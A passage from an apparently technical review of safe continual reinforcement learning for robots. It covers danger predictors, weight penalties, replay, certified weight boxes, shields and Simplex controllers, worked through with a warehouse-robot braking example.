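$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i}\, P(\text{failure at step } t+i).$$

If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the predicted chances over three steps are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. The total is 0.01 + 0.045 + 0.162, or about 0.22, so the recovery policy would take over if the threshold were 0.1. The robot also learns from these corrected actions, but only the task policy changes.

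The real-robot tests used a Franka Panda arm, which chose actions about five times a second. It had to push a fragile object to a spot behind a wall, push an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kick a ball across uneven turf without letting it cross the boundary. For each task, people guided the arm through 40 to 80 demonstrations of each kind, which took a total of 30 to 60 minutes. Over 50 training episodes per task, the arm had 73.1% fewer failures than with ordinary fine-tuning. Its average reward rose 11.3% from its level before online training, compared with about 15% for ordinary fine-tuning, which started from lower scores.

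In simulation, failures fell by an average of 43.6%, but the four tasks still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes each in a million training steps. Looking ahead mattered most in the simulated ball game, where using a simpler predictor without the world model led to 92% more failures.

### When the danger predictor is out of date

Li, Lei and colleagues keep the world model and the recovery policy fixed during online learning, because the robot collects too few failures to retrain the recovery policy well. This also protects both from bad updates. But the world model can predict only the dangers that people anticipated. For the real tests, the training failures came from people steering the arm into failures it would probably encounter. In simulation, they came from noisy runs of the same policy in the same tasks.

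A predictor trained on a dry floor would wrongly predict that the robot could stop in time on the warehouse's wet floor, so the recovery policy would never take over. Even if it did, it would time its braking for a dry floor. The predictor would pass a test of whether it had retained its training, even though that training would not be sufficient to keep the robot safe on the wet floor.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested how well a fixed failure predictor works after a robot's task or policy version changes. They replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, controlled by four models that act on camera images and written instructions. They measured the chance that the predictor gives a failing run a higher danger score than a successful run of the same task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.62 on the task the predictor had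 learned from and 0.536 after an unannounced switch to another task or policy version. Lowering the alarm threshold would not have fixed this, because it does not change the order of the scores.

The predictor in this experiment takes the policy's internal signals as input, so updating the policy could make the predictor less reliable even if nothing in the building has changed. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the new weights, because the task changed at the same time.

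Jadhav and colleagues then let the predictor learn on site. After each run, the system received a single success-or-failure label and refitted only the predictor's last layer. The score rose to 0.656, compared with 0.613 for a predictor that started afresh at the switch. Predictors can evidently catch up, but this one needed failures to learn from and still misranked about one pair in three. It also only monitored the runs. If its alarms had triggered a recovery policy, nobody would have known which of the interrupted runs would have failed, and false alarms would have been harder to correct.

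Engineers can also prepare a failure detector for changes they expect. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains detectors on examples of likely changes, which improves their performance under such changes, but warns that performance may still degrade under others.

The robot can also hand control to a recovery policy when the predictor is unsure. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train a critic that estimates both the danger of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the danger is too high or there is too little evidence. In two simulated tasks and one real task, plugging in a USB connector, this cut unsafe events by 13.4 to 57.1% compared with earlier recovery methods. Shithil and Liu don't claim that it rules out violations, since the critic and the recovery policy both learn from limited data.

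This approach should help most when the new danger looks different from anything in the record, as a new kind of obstacle would. It may not help on the wet floor. If the robot's sensors don't detect the water, the situation looks like thousands of others in the record, and the critic can give a wrong estimate with high confidence.

### Adapting after training in simulation

Josifovski and colleagues let the danger predictor keep learning on the real robot. They first train a policy in simulation under widely varying conditions, so that the real arm is likely to fall within the simulated range. In their first task, a KUKA arm moves two joints to reach a target and stay there. The simulation varies joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000 and adds 20% noise to the policy's observations. One critic learns to estimate reward and another to estimate cost, which arises when a joint reaches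 its safety limit.

Each update depends on the estimated cost. If the estimate is well above the limit, the update only reduces cost, and if it is well below, the update only increases reward. Near the limit, the update combines the two aims and removes the part of each that conflicts with the other. On the real arm, the experimenters tightened the cost limit to a tenth of its value in simulation and added elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most in simulation.

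The arm adapted to four targets in turn, for 100 episodes each. Unlike the version that adapted for reward alone, it stayed within the original cost limit on average and moved toward the stricter one. It did this partly by slowing down near the target or by not approaching targets close to a joint limit. This is safer, but the arm completes less of its task.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting the stand. The policy from simulation succeeded in 20% of attempts on the real arm before adaptation and 60% after. The average cost fell from 0.1 to 0.0. These are averages over five training runs, each adapting to a single box position.

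A cost critic that keeps learning can adapt to a new site, but in both tasks it received a cost only after a violation. The experimenters could tolerate violations because fixed protections limited the harm. Each episode ended as soon as a joint reached its limit or the arm collided with something, and in the first task the joints could turn no faster than 20 degrees per second. The warehouse robot can learn about the pedestrian zone with as little harm only if engineers place the boundary that triggers a cost well short of where people walk.

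The method also assumes that conditions on the real robot lie within the range covered in simulation, and it cannot detect when they don't. If wear took a joint outside that range, the critic would have to learn about the change from new violations. The penalty on weight changes can also slow the response. When the policy from simulation performed badly on the real arm, the arm took longer to become safe with the penalty than without it, because the penalty preserved the old behaviour whether or not it was safe.

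## Keeping a safety constraint while the weights change

Josifovski and colleagues penalised weight changes while their robot arm adapted. The penalty preserved the arm's old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was safe. Such penalties make harmful weight changes less likely but don't rule them out. A newer approach is to prove in advance that a whole range of weights is safe, then keep training inside that range.

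### A spring on every weight

The arm's penalty, elastic weight consolidation, comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Suppose a network has learned task A and now trains on task B. Many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so there is probably a good setting for task B close to the one that worked for task A. To stay near it, training minimises

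$$E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[F_1(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\Big].$$

The first term, $E_B$, is the error on task B alone. The bracket has one entry for each weight, where $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$ and $a_i$ is its value at the end of task A. The penalty grows as the weight moves away from $a_i$ in either direction, and it grows faster for weights that mattered more to task A, as measured by $F_i$. $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

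$F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, engineers run the finished network on examples from task A and calculate how steeply the log-probability of its output changes with weight $i$. They square that slope for each example and average the squares. They can then discard the examples and keep only the old weights and one importance score for each.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on agents that learned ten Atari games in turn. Each game was worth at most 1 point, given for play at human level or better. Without the penalty, the agents never learned to play more than one game, and their total score stayed below 1. With it, they learned several games but scored lower than ten networks trained separately.

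### How a larger reward wins

The two-weight network from the first section shows why such a penalty can fail. The robot's speed is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the weights 0.4 and −0.4 make it stop at the yellow line when it carries a box. Both inputs are 1 at the line, so the two weights matter equally, and both importance scores can be set to 1. The new task, carrying boxes down open aisles, calls for $w_1 = 1$. If $k$ is the importance of the new task in the reward, training minimises

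$$\frac{k}{2}(w_1 - 1)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1 - 0.4)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_2 + 0.4)^2.$$

At the minimum, $w_2$ stays at −0.4 and $w_1$ moves to $0.4 + 0.6\,k/(k+\lambda)$, so the robot's speed at the line is $0.6\,k/(k+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$ and $k = 1$, it crosses at 0.06 m/s. If the developers raise $k$ to 81, it crosses at 0.54 m/s, close to the 0.6 m/s it would reach with no penalty. Increasing $\lambda$ lowers the speed but never brings it to zero, and for any fixed $\lambda$, a large enough $k$ brings the speed arbitrarily close to 0.6 m/s.

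The penalty also steers training away from the weights 1 and −1, which would handle both tasks perfectly because only the sum of the weights matters at the line. It applies to each weight separately, so moving both weights adds a larger penalty than moving one, even when the two changes cancel out. A full Fisher matrix would include how pairs of weights work together. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use only its diagonal, one number per weight, to keep the computation manageable.

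The importance scores can be wrong. In one experiment, adding random noise to the weights of a trained game-player hurt its play even when the noise was restricted to changes that the scores rated as harmless. It is also unclear whether the penalty works for a long series of tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Huszár questioned its use for more.

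### Preserving reward without preserving safety

Even a perfect penalty would protect only what the system learned on the old task. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), using simulated running robots that repeatedly lost and regained legs. A speed limit applied throughout, but the reward rose with speed, so the robots had an incentive to break the limit.

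Adding the penalty to ordinary training barely changed a two-legged robot's final reward, which was 2,079 without the penalty and 2,037 with it. The safety cost, which counts speeding, fell only from 7,368 to 6,423. For a four-legged robot, both rose, the reward from 3,282 to 3,645 and the safety cost from 9,181 to 11,062. Results varied considerably across the five runs of each method, but clearly neither robot learned to respect the speed limit from the penalty.

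Safety improved when the experimenters subtracted five times the cost from the reward during training, which made obeying the limit part of the behaviour the penalty protected. The cost fell to 393 for the two-legged robot and 312 for the four-legged one, with final rewards of 1,631 and 2,690. In a harder test, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. The same change cut the cost in that test by about four-fifths but lowered the success rate from 88% to 14%.

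Where the cost enters the training also matters. Coursey and colleagues also tried adding it to the training error instead of subtracting it from the reward, and suggest that the other terms then outweighed it. The figures they report for this version are identical to those for the version with no cost term, so the cost may have had no effect at all. That would happen if it was added as a plain number, which gives training no direction for changing the weights.

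Lowering the importance scores of weights associated with violations was meant to let the network unlearn unsafe behaviour, but the two-legged robot's cost stayed at 6,294. The lower scores allowed those weights to change without pushing them toward safer values.

Training under an explicit cost limit, described in the previous section, also failed to preserve the constraint. One such method solved the arm's tasks 85% of the time, but violations rose sharply when the task changed from the faucet to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They rose sharply again when the button task returned. In all these experiments the learner was told when the task changed, which a robot in a real building often wouldn't be.

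### Replaying the cases that matter

The other common defence is replay, which mixes stored examples from the old task into the new training. It would work in the two-weight network because old examples of the yellow line penalise the wrong speed at the line but leave the individual weights free to move.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that replay needs storage that grows with the number of tasks. It can also interfere with new learning. In Coursey and colleagues' test with the two-legged robot, replay led to the least forgetting but by far the lowest reward, 505. Its safety cost was low largely because the robot ran slowly. On the other two benchmarks, replay ran out of memory.

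In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) retrained networks that had mathematically proved properties and counted how many of those properties still held. Their aircraft networks, which recommend manoeuvres to avoid collisions, must never report "no conflict" in certain dangerous situations. Their image networks must give the same label when every pixel changes slightly, and their income network must give the same prediction for two people who differ only in gender.

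| Network | Properties proved before retraining | Kept with new data only | Kept with 20% of the old data added | Kept with a few targeted cases added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (42 networks) | 42 | 37 | 42 | 41 |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 23 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pham and Sun made the targeted cases by drawing random inputs from the region that each property covers and labelling them with the old network's answers. In the photograph test, 250 of these cases preserved all 25 properties, while about 5,000 ordinary old photographs preserved only four. Ordinary data rarely falls inside the small regions that the properties cover. The warehouse robot's developers would probably do better to replay a few hundred stops at the yellow line than thousands of random trips.

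The income network kept all its properties without any protection. Pham and Sun suggest this was because its new data resembled the old. But an operator can't assume that new data will be similar, and targeted replay failed for one of the 42 aircraft networks, so someone still has to check the network after it adapts.

### A box of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the springs with walls. They look for a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight settings in which every setting provably satisfies a stated property. The simplest such region is a box, which gives each weight an upper and a lower limit. Training can then use any data and any algorithm, as long as it moves each weight that leaves the box back to the nearest limit:

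$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \text{clip}(\hat{\theta},\ \theta_0 - \alpha,\ \theta_0 + \alpha).$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the original weights, $\alpha$ holds the distance each may move, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the setting that training proposes.

To prove that a box is safe, one has to cover infinitely many networks at once. Interval bound propagation does this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Take one neuron that sets the robot's speed to $\max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$, with weights 0.4 and −1. At the yellow line both inputs are 1, the sum is −0.6 and the speed is 0. Now let each weight move by up to 0.3:

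- $w_1$ lies between 0.1 and 0.7, and $w_2$ between −1.3 and −0.7.
- The sum lies between $0.1 - 1.3 = -1.2$ and $0.7 - 0.7 = 0$.
- The speed lies between $\max(0, -1.2)$ and $\max(0, 0)$, which are both 0.

The robot therefore stops at the line with any weights in the box. If training in the aisles would raise $w_1$ to 0.85, clipping reduces it to 0.7. The robot then drives down the aisles at 0.7 m/s instead of 0.4, and it still stops at the line. A larger reward for speed cannot raise $w_1$ above 0.7.

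The shape of the box limits what the robot can learn. Fixing $w_2$ at −1 and letting $w_1$ move by 0.6 would also be safe, and would allow the ideal aisle speed of 1 m/s. A search for the box with the largest volume picks the square one because it has no information about which weight the next task will need. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same problem in a network that learned handwritten digits two at a time. Inside the largest box they found, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Accuracy rose to 73% when they used a small sample of the second task to decide which weights to leave free, and froze the other 82.5% of the weights. An operator can do this only if they have some data from the new site before adaptation begins.

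In a deeper network, each layer's output range becomes the next layer's input range. The calculation is fast, taking at most about four times as much computation as running the network once, but it doesn't account for how neurons' values depend on each other. Suppose a value $h$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and feeds two outputs, $2h$ and $h$. The first output is always larger, but its interval bounds are 0.4 to 1.2 and the second's are 0.2 to 0.6. Because these ranges overlap, the bounds can't be used to prove which output is larger. The error is always on the cautious side, so it can make a box smaller than necessary but can't make it unsafe.

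When the system has several old tasks to protect, it computes a box for each and trains only where the boxes overlap. If one task allows $w_1$ to lie between 0.1 and 0.7 and another allows 0.5 to 1.1, both guarantees hold when $w_1$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. Each further task can only shrink this overlap. If engineers have kept some old data, they can compute one new box around the current weights for all the tasks together, which may give training a larger range of weights to search.

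### From probabilities to a safe choice

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies these boxes to reinforcement learning. Engineers first label every action that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is critical if it has at least one such action. The property to preserve is that the policy's most likely action is safe in every critical state.

"Most likely" is awkward for the search, because the answer flips abruptly from safe to unsafe as the weights change. SafeAdapt therefore works with the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly. If a state has $M$ safe actions, it requires

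$$P_{\text{safe}} > \frac{M}{1+M}.$$

Dividing by $M$ shows that the safe actions have an average probability above $1/(1+M)$, so at least one of them exceeds that value. The unsafe actions together have a probability below $1 - M/(1+M) = 1/(1+M)$, so none of them can reach it. The most likely action is therefore safe.

With three safe actions, the threshold for their total probability is 0.75. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability over 0.25 and the unsafe actions together have less than 0.25, so the most probable action is safe. A total of 0.72 isn't enough, because the three safe actions could have 0.24 each and an unsafe one 0.28. But a policy below the threshold can still be safe. Safe actions at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 total only 0.70, yet the first is still more probable than an unsafe action at 0.3.

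SafeAdapt uses the largest $M$ found in any critical state to set one threshold for all of them. It then searches for a large box in which interval bounds keep every critical state above that threshold, and clips each update back into the box.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation in two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples on a five-by-five grid and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task rearranges the apples. Before adaptation, every policy was safe in all the old task's critical states. The figures are averages over ten training runs.

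| Game | Method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe trajectories | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Plain fine-tuning | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
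| Poisoned Apple | Elastic weight consolidation | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, after plain fine-tuning, the agent chose safely in 88% of the critical states but completed only 10% of its journeys safely, because one wrong choice on its path ends the journey. The penalty helped, but four journeys in ten still ended in a hole. The experiment used a single penalty strength in both games, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more safety. SafeAdapt kept the agent's choices safe in every critical state and did equally well on the new task.

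In Poisoned Apple, agents updated with either unprotected method no longer chose the safe action in some critical states. Every journey was still safe because none passed through those states. A different starting position or a later update could lead an agent into one of them, so testing an updated robot only by watching it work can miss the damage. Checking individual states would find it before an agent reached them.

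SafeAdapt preserves safety but not skill on the old task. In Poisoned Apple, the old-task reward fell from 1.96 before adaptation to 0.91, the same as after plain fine-tuning. The agent still avoided the poisoned apples but had become much worse at collecting the good ones.

On larger lakes with a different layout, SafeAdapt again kept every critical state safe. Its success rate on the new task was 100% on four-by-four and six-by-six grids and 88% on an eight-by-eight grid. The other two methods always solved the new task, but on the largest grid, no journeys in the old task were safe after plain fine-tuning, and 12% were safe with the penalty.

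### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof needs a finite list of states, so that someone can check every critical one. A grid of 16 squares has such a list, but a robot's positions, speeds and camera images are continuous, so engineers would first have to divide them into coarse steps.

The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. During learning, agents usually pick actions at random, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so that they try new things. In a state with three safe actions, a policy just above the threshold could still give an unsafe action a probability of almost 25%. An agent that passed through ten such states would have about a 6% chance of avoiding the unsafe action every time. To keep the guarantee, a robot that explores while people walk past would therefore need a separate check that blocks unsafe actions.

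Engineers must also know which actions are unsafe, and every critical state must have a safe alternative. That is harder to ensure for machines with momentum. At 1.8 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 0.60 m to stop on a dry floor, so it has no safe action left once it is half a metre from a person. The labels would have to mark the fast approach as unsafe before the robot gets that close. On a wet floor it needs 0.69 m to stop, so labels based on the dry floor would mark fast approaches as unsafe too late.

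The most important limitation for on-site adaptation is that the certificate covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, it guarantees that the agent would still avoid the original holes, but the agent may fall into the new ones while it learns where they are. The agent also receives a signal identifying which lake it is on, so it can behave differently on each. A robot gets no such signal when a floor it works on becomes slippery overnight.

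*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a system that tries to update the constraint itself. The system estimates current conditions, forecasts the next ones and tightens its limits if it may not adapt in time. In a simulated motorway-merging task, this led to fewer violations than fixed constraints did. But it depends on good estimates of the conditions, so it lacks the certainty that made the box attractive.

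### How far the boxes reach in larger networks

Interval bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, especially for the early layers, because uncertainty there passes through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may be practically frozen, with room to learn only near the output.

In their experiments, they certified boxes for a whole network only with small models that read handwritten digits. For photographs, they used ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, but certified and retrained only its final classifier. For language, they used frozen embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts text, from models by OpenAI, Voyage and others. They trained a single layer on top of these to recognise hate speech or judge whether a review was positive.

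In the hate-speech test, a minimum accuracy was certified on the original dataset before the layer was updated on five others. The updated layers often kept a substantial guaranteed accuracy on the original dataset, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new one. This would help a company adapt a content filter without testing it again from scratch. The language model itself never changed, so the test doesn't show that a whole language model can be fine-tuned inside a certified box.

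The guarantee here is also weaker than SafeAdapt's. It concerns average accuracy on data like the original, so the permitted errors could all fall on one kind of message. And since nobody can test every possible message, the result needs a margin for chance. If the worst network in the box scores 90% on 1,000 independently drawn messages, the standard calculation subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039,$$

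which leaves a guarantee of about 86% accuracy with 95% confidence.

The extra computing time is modest for small networks. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds with a certified box, including 13 seconds to compute the box, compared with 16 seconds with ordinary training.

### Reusing and repairing an old proof

Engineers can also let training change the weights freely and prove the property again afterwards. To save work, Cheng and Yan reuse the old proof's limits on each layer, simplified models of the network, and bounds on how fast its output can change. Suppose an output stays at least 2 units below its safe limit across the original input range and can rise by at most 10 units for each unit of change in the input. The old proof then extends to inputs up to 0.2 units outside that range.

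Pham and Sun go further and repair the network if the proof fails. Their certificate stores an allowed range for every neuron. Suppose a neuron must stay between 0 and 12, and after retraining its weighted inputs add up to between 2 and 15. The new range is 13 wide and the allowed range is only 12 wide, so shifting it can't make it fit. If the inputs instead added up to between 5 and 14, the range would be 9 wide, and subtracting any number between 2 and 5 would bring the neuron within its limits. The method would subtract the midpoint, 3.5.

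When no shift works, the method checks whether the certificate's limits are stricter than the property requires. One aircraft network lost its proved property after retraining, and none of the neurons in its last layer could be shifted back into range. The property required only that the "no conflict" output not be the highest, and the old limits were stricter than that. Relaxing two of them made the repair possible, and the repair lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%.

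Pham and Sun preserved all the properties in the table above by combining targeted replay, a penalty for breaking the certificates and this repair step. Only that one network needed the repair. Unlike a box, this method can't guarantee in advance that an update will succeed, and a robot that learns as it works would use unverified weights until the check finished.

Repeated updates caused a different problem, the loss of earlier skills that no proof covered. Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, proved 25 properties about them, and then retrained it four times, adding two new digits each time. They stored no old data, yet all 25 properties survived. After the last update, the network recognised the newest digits, 8 and 9, more than 95% of the time, and 0 and 1 between 64% and 78% of the time. Its accuracy was zero on the digits 2 to 7, which had neither proven properties nor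 replayed examples.

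## Enforcing limits outside the learned policy

Penalties, replay and certified boxes all act on the policy's weights. Engineers can also let the weights change freely and restrict what the robot does with the policy's output. For example, a separate program can check every command before it reaches the motors and pass only those that keep the robot out of the pedestrian zone. Like the motor controller's speed cap, this limit doesn't depend on the weights, so it holds even if an update erases everything the policy learned about the zone.

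The checking program needs correct readings of the robot's position and speed, and a correct model of how the robot and its surroundings respond. It also needs enough time to act and a safe action to fall back on.

### Checking each action

A shield is a program outside the learned policy that limits which actions a robot can take. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield assigns a set of allowed actions to each state. If the policy's action is in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes an allowed action, such as the one with the highest estimated reward.

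*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that builds shields for small grid worlds. The software first writes out a model of the environment, with the probability of each result of each action. It uses this model to calculate the risk that each action will lead to a forbidden state, then blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one test, an agent crosses a slippery floor beside lava, and the threshold determines how far from the lava the agent must stay.

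In the warehouse, driving right beside the yellow line might carry a 3% risk of sliding over it, while driving half a metre further away might carry a 0.1% risk. A threshold of 1% would block the first and allow the second. But the threshold applies to one decision at a time, so a robot that took a hundred separate 1% risks would have a 63% chance of crossing the line at least once.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

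The Simplex architecture switches between whole controllers instead of correcting single actions. An advanced controller, here the learned policy, normally drives the robot. A baseline controller, simple enough to verify, can take over, and switching logic decides which one is in charge. Engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers and updating control systems while they run, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

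The switching logic relies on a recoverable region, the set of states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller will keep the system safe. This region excludes states where the robot is outside the pedestrian zone but moving too fast to stop before reaching it.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, give the procedure for each control cycle:

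1. Read the current state and the action that the advanced controller proposes.
2. Calculate every state the system could reach by the end of the cycle if it took that action.
3. If all those states lie in the recoverable region, carry out the action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the baseline controller's action.

Enforcing limits outside the learned policy restricts the learned controller's authority without verifying the controller, as Zheng and colleagues explain. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) applies this approach to a policy that keeps learning on a real machine, with the aim of keeping the machine safe whether or not the learning succeeds.

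Proofs about physical systems are usually conservative, so the region proved safe can be much smaller than it needs to be, which makes the baseline controller take over too often. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge the region while the system runs. In their simplest example, a quantity $x$ must stay between −3 and 8, and the initial proof covers −1 to 2. When the advanced controller proposes moving $x$ to 4, the software tries to prove that the baseline controller would be safe from there. The proof succeeds, and the region grows to cover −1 to 4.

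The same attempt fails at 6, because the baseline controller would keep going up and pass 8. The software then searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region. Moving down twice works, so the software adds this sequence to the baseline controller and extends the region to 6. A second patch extends the region to 8.

In a simulated racing car, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, extending it took less than a second each time, and an ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds. A real car might not be able to wait for a new proof, but the baseline controller can drive in the meantime, and the proof can be used the next time the situation arises.

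### When the robot must start to brake

The handover has to come early enough for the baseline controller to work. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a rule for a train that must stop before a certain point, and it works equally well for a warehouse robot approaching the yellow line. The robot is a distance $D$ from the line and moving at speed $v$. Every $T$ seconds, it either speeds up at a rate $A$ or brakes at a rate $B$. It may speed up only if

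$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le D.$$

The first two terms are the distance it covers before the next check. The third is the distance it would then need to stop from its new, higher speed.

Let $T$ be 0.2 seconds and $A$ be 1 m/s². The friction values used earlier, 0.7 for the dry floor and 0.5 for the wet one, give braking rates of 6.9 and 4.9 m/s². Suppose an update has removed the policy's learned response to the line, so it always outputs a command to speed up.

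| Check | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the line (m) | Distance needed if dry (m) | Distance needed if wet (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

On the dry floor, the robot passes the first three checks. At the fourth, it would need 0.58 m but has only 0.20 m, so the baseline controller takes over and brakes. The robot stops about 1 cm before the line.

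A simpler rule might test only whether the robot could stop before the line if it braked immediately. At the fourth check, the robot could stop within 0.19 m, so this rule would let it speed up again. The robot would then travel 0.34 m before the next check and cross the line.

The full rule works for as long as the robot runs, however the policy chooses its proposals. If the robot can stop in time at one check, it can also stop in time at the next, because it has either passed the test for speeding up or started braking.

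If the rule uses the dry-floor braking rate on the wet floor, the robot still passes the third check. It then needs 0.26 m to stop from 1.6 m/s but has only 0.20 m, so it slides 6 cm over the line. With the wet-floor rate, it would fail the third check and stop 30 cm short. Even on the dry floor, the robot would cross the line if it were 2 cm closer to it than its sensors reported.

### Sensing, time and a safe way out

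*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured how much such requirements matter for simulated robot arms. The policy proposes half a second of movement at a time. A filter copies the exact state of the simulator and simulates the movement to look for violations, such as pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm. If it finds one, it tries 15 other proposals from the same policy. If all of those are unsafe, it tries two fallback movements that lift the arm.

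With perfect information, the filter raised the share of episodes without violations by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points on two families of benchmarks. Bolla then added errors to the object positions that the filter received. A median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the improvement on one set of tasks and 34% on another.

The filter was also too slow to run in real time. The arm made a new decision every 0.25 seconds, but on Bolla's computer the filter took 5 to 8 seconds to find a replacement for an unsafe movement. The simulation could pause during the search, but a real arm would need a faster check or a fallback it could start immediately.

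On both sets of tasks, when the policy's first proposal was unsafe, all 64 proposals that Bolla sampled were unsafe more than 40% of the time. The fallbacks mattered more than the choice among proposals. With one of the policies, a filter that went straight to the fallbacks came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety on one set of tasks and within 3.5 points on the other.

Learned danger predictors couldn't replace the exact simulator. The best of them gave a dangerous case a higher score than a safe one 86% of the time, but a predictor that never saw the proposed action did just as well. When the predictors had to rank proposals made in the same situation, they were right only 55 to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised dangerous situations but could hardly tell which action would avoid the danger. Such a predictor might be good enough to trigger a handover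 to a verified controller, but not to choose a safe action.

### When the surroundings no longer match the model

A shield with an outdated model can be too permissive, as on the wet floor, or too strict. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that when a shield's assumptions fail, it may block useful behaviour or stop the system from ever finishing its task. Its proposed method detects broken assumptions and repairs the shield's rules during operation.

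Engineers can also prepare for several possible environments in advance. Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), start with equations for how the system moves, a control program, and a computer-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe. A verification-preserving model update changes the equations, for example by adding a disturbance or letting a stationary obstacle move, and adjusts the program and the proof to match. Engineers usually make these updates at design time, producing a set of models, each with its own proof.

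The system begins work without knowing which model is right. If $M_t$ is the set of models that its observations haven't yet ruled out, it may take only the actions in

$$\bigcap_{m \in M_t} \text{Safe}_m(s),$$

which are the actions that every remaining model counts as safe in state $s$. After each action, it discards any model that doesn't fit what happened. A warehouse robot with a dry-floor model and a wet-floor model would at first leave enough room to stop on a wet floor. Once it had braked and slowed at 6.9 m/s², it could discard the wet-floor model and drive closer to the line. The system can also choose safe actions that help to tell the models apart.

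Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control that followed another car. An unknown factor that changed between episodes altered how strongly the car responded to commands. In 1,000 training episodes the method had no safety violations, and it avoided 204 crashes that occurred with an earlier method.

The guarantee holds only if at least one model in the original set is accurate, some action is always safe under every remaining model, and the environment doesn't change while the system narrows down the models. If somebody mopped the floor after the robot had discarded the wet-floor model, the robot would no longer leave enough room. An operator would have to restore the full set whenever conditions might have changed.

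Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with bounds that the system tightens as it measures its surroundings. In one of their train examples, a command $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, where $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are unknown. If $\theta$ is at least $\underline{\theta}$ and $\varphi$ is at most $\overline{\varphi}$, then full braking is certain to slow the train at a rate of at least

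$$\underline{\theta}B - \overline{\varphi}.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's full braking command is 7 m/s², and engineers know only that $\theta$ is at least 0.7 and $\varphi$ at most 0.4. The shield can then assume 4.5 m/s² of braking, which stops the robot from 1.6 m/s in 28 cm. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.1, it can assume 6.55 m/s², and the stopping distance falls to 20 cm.

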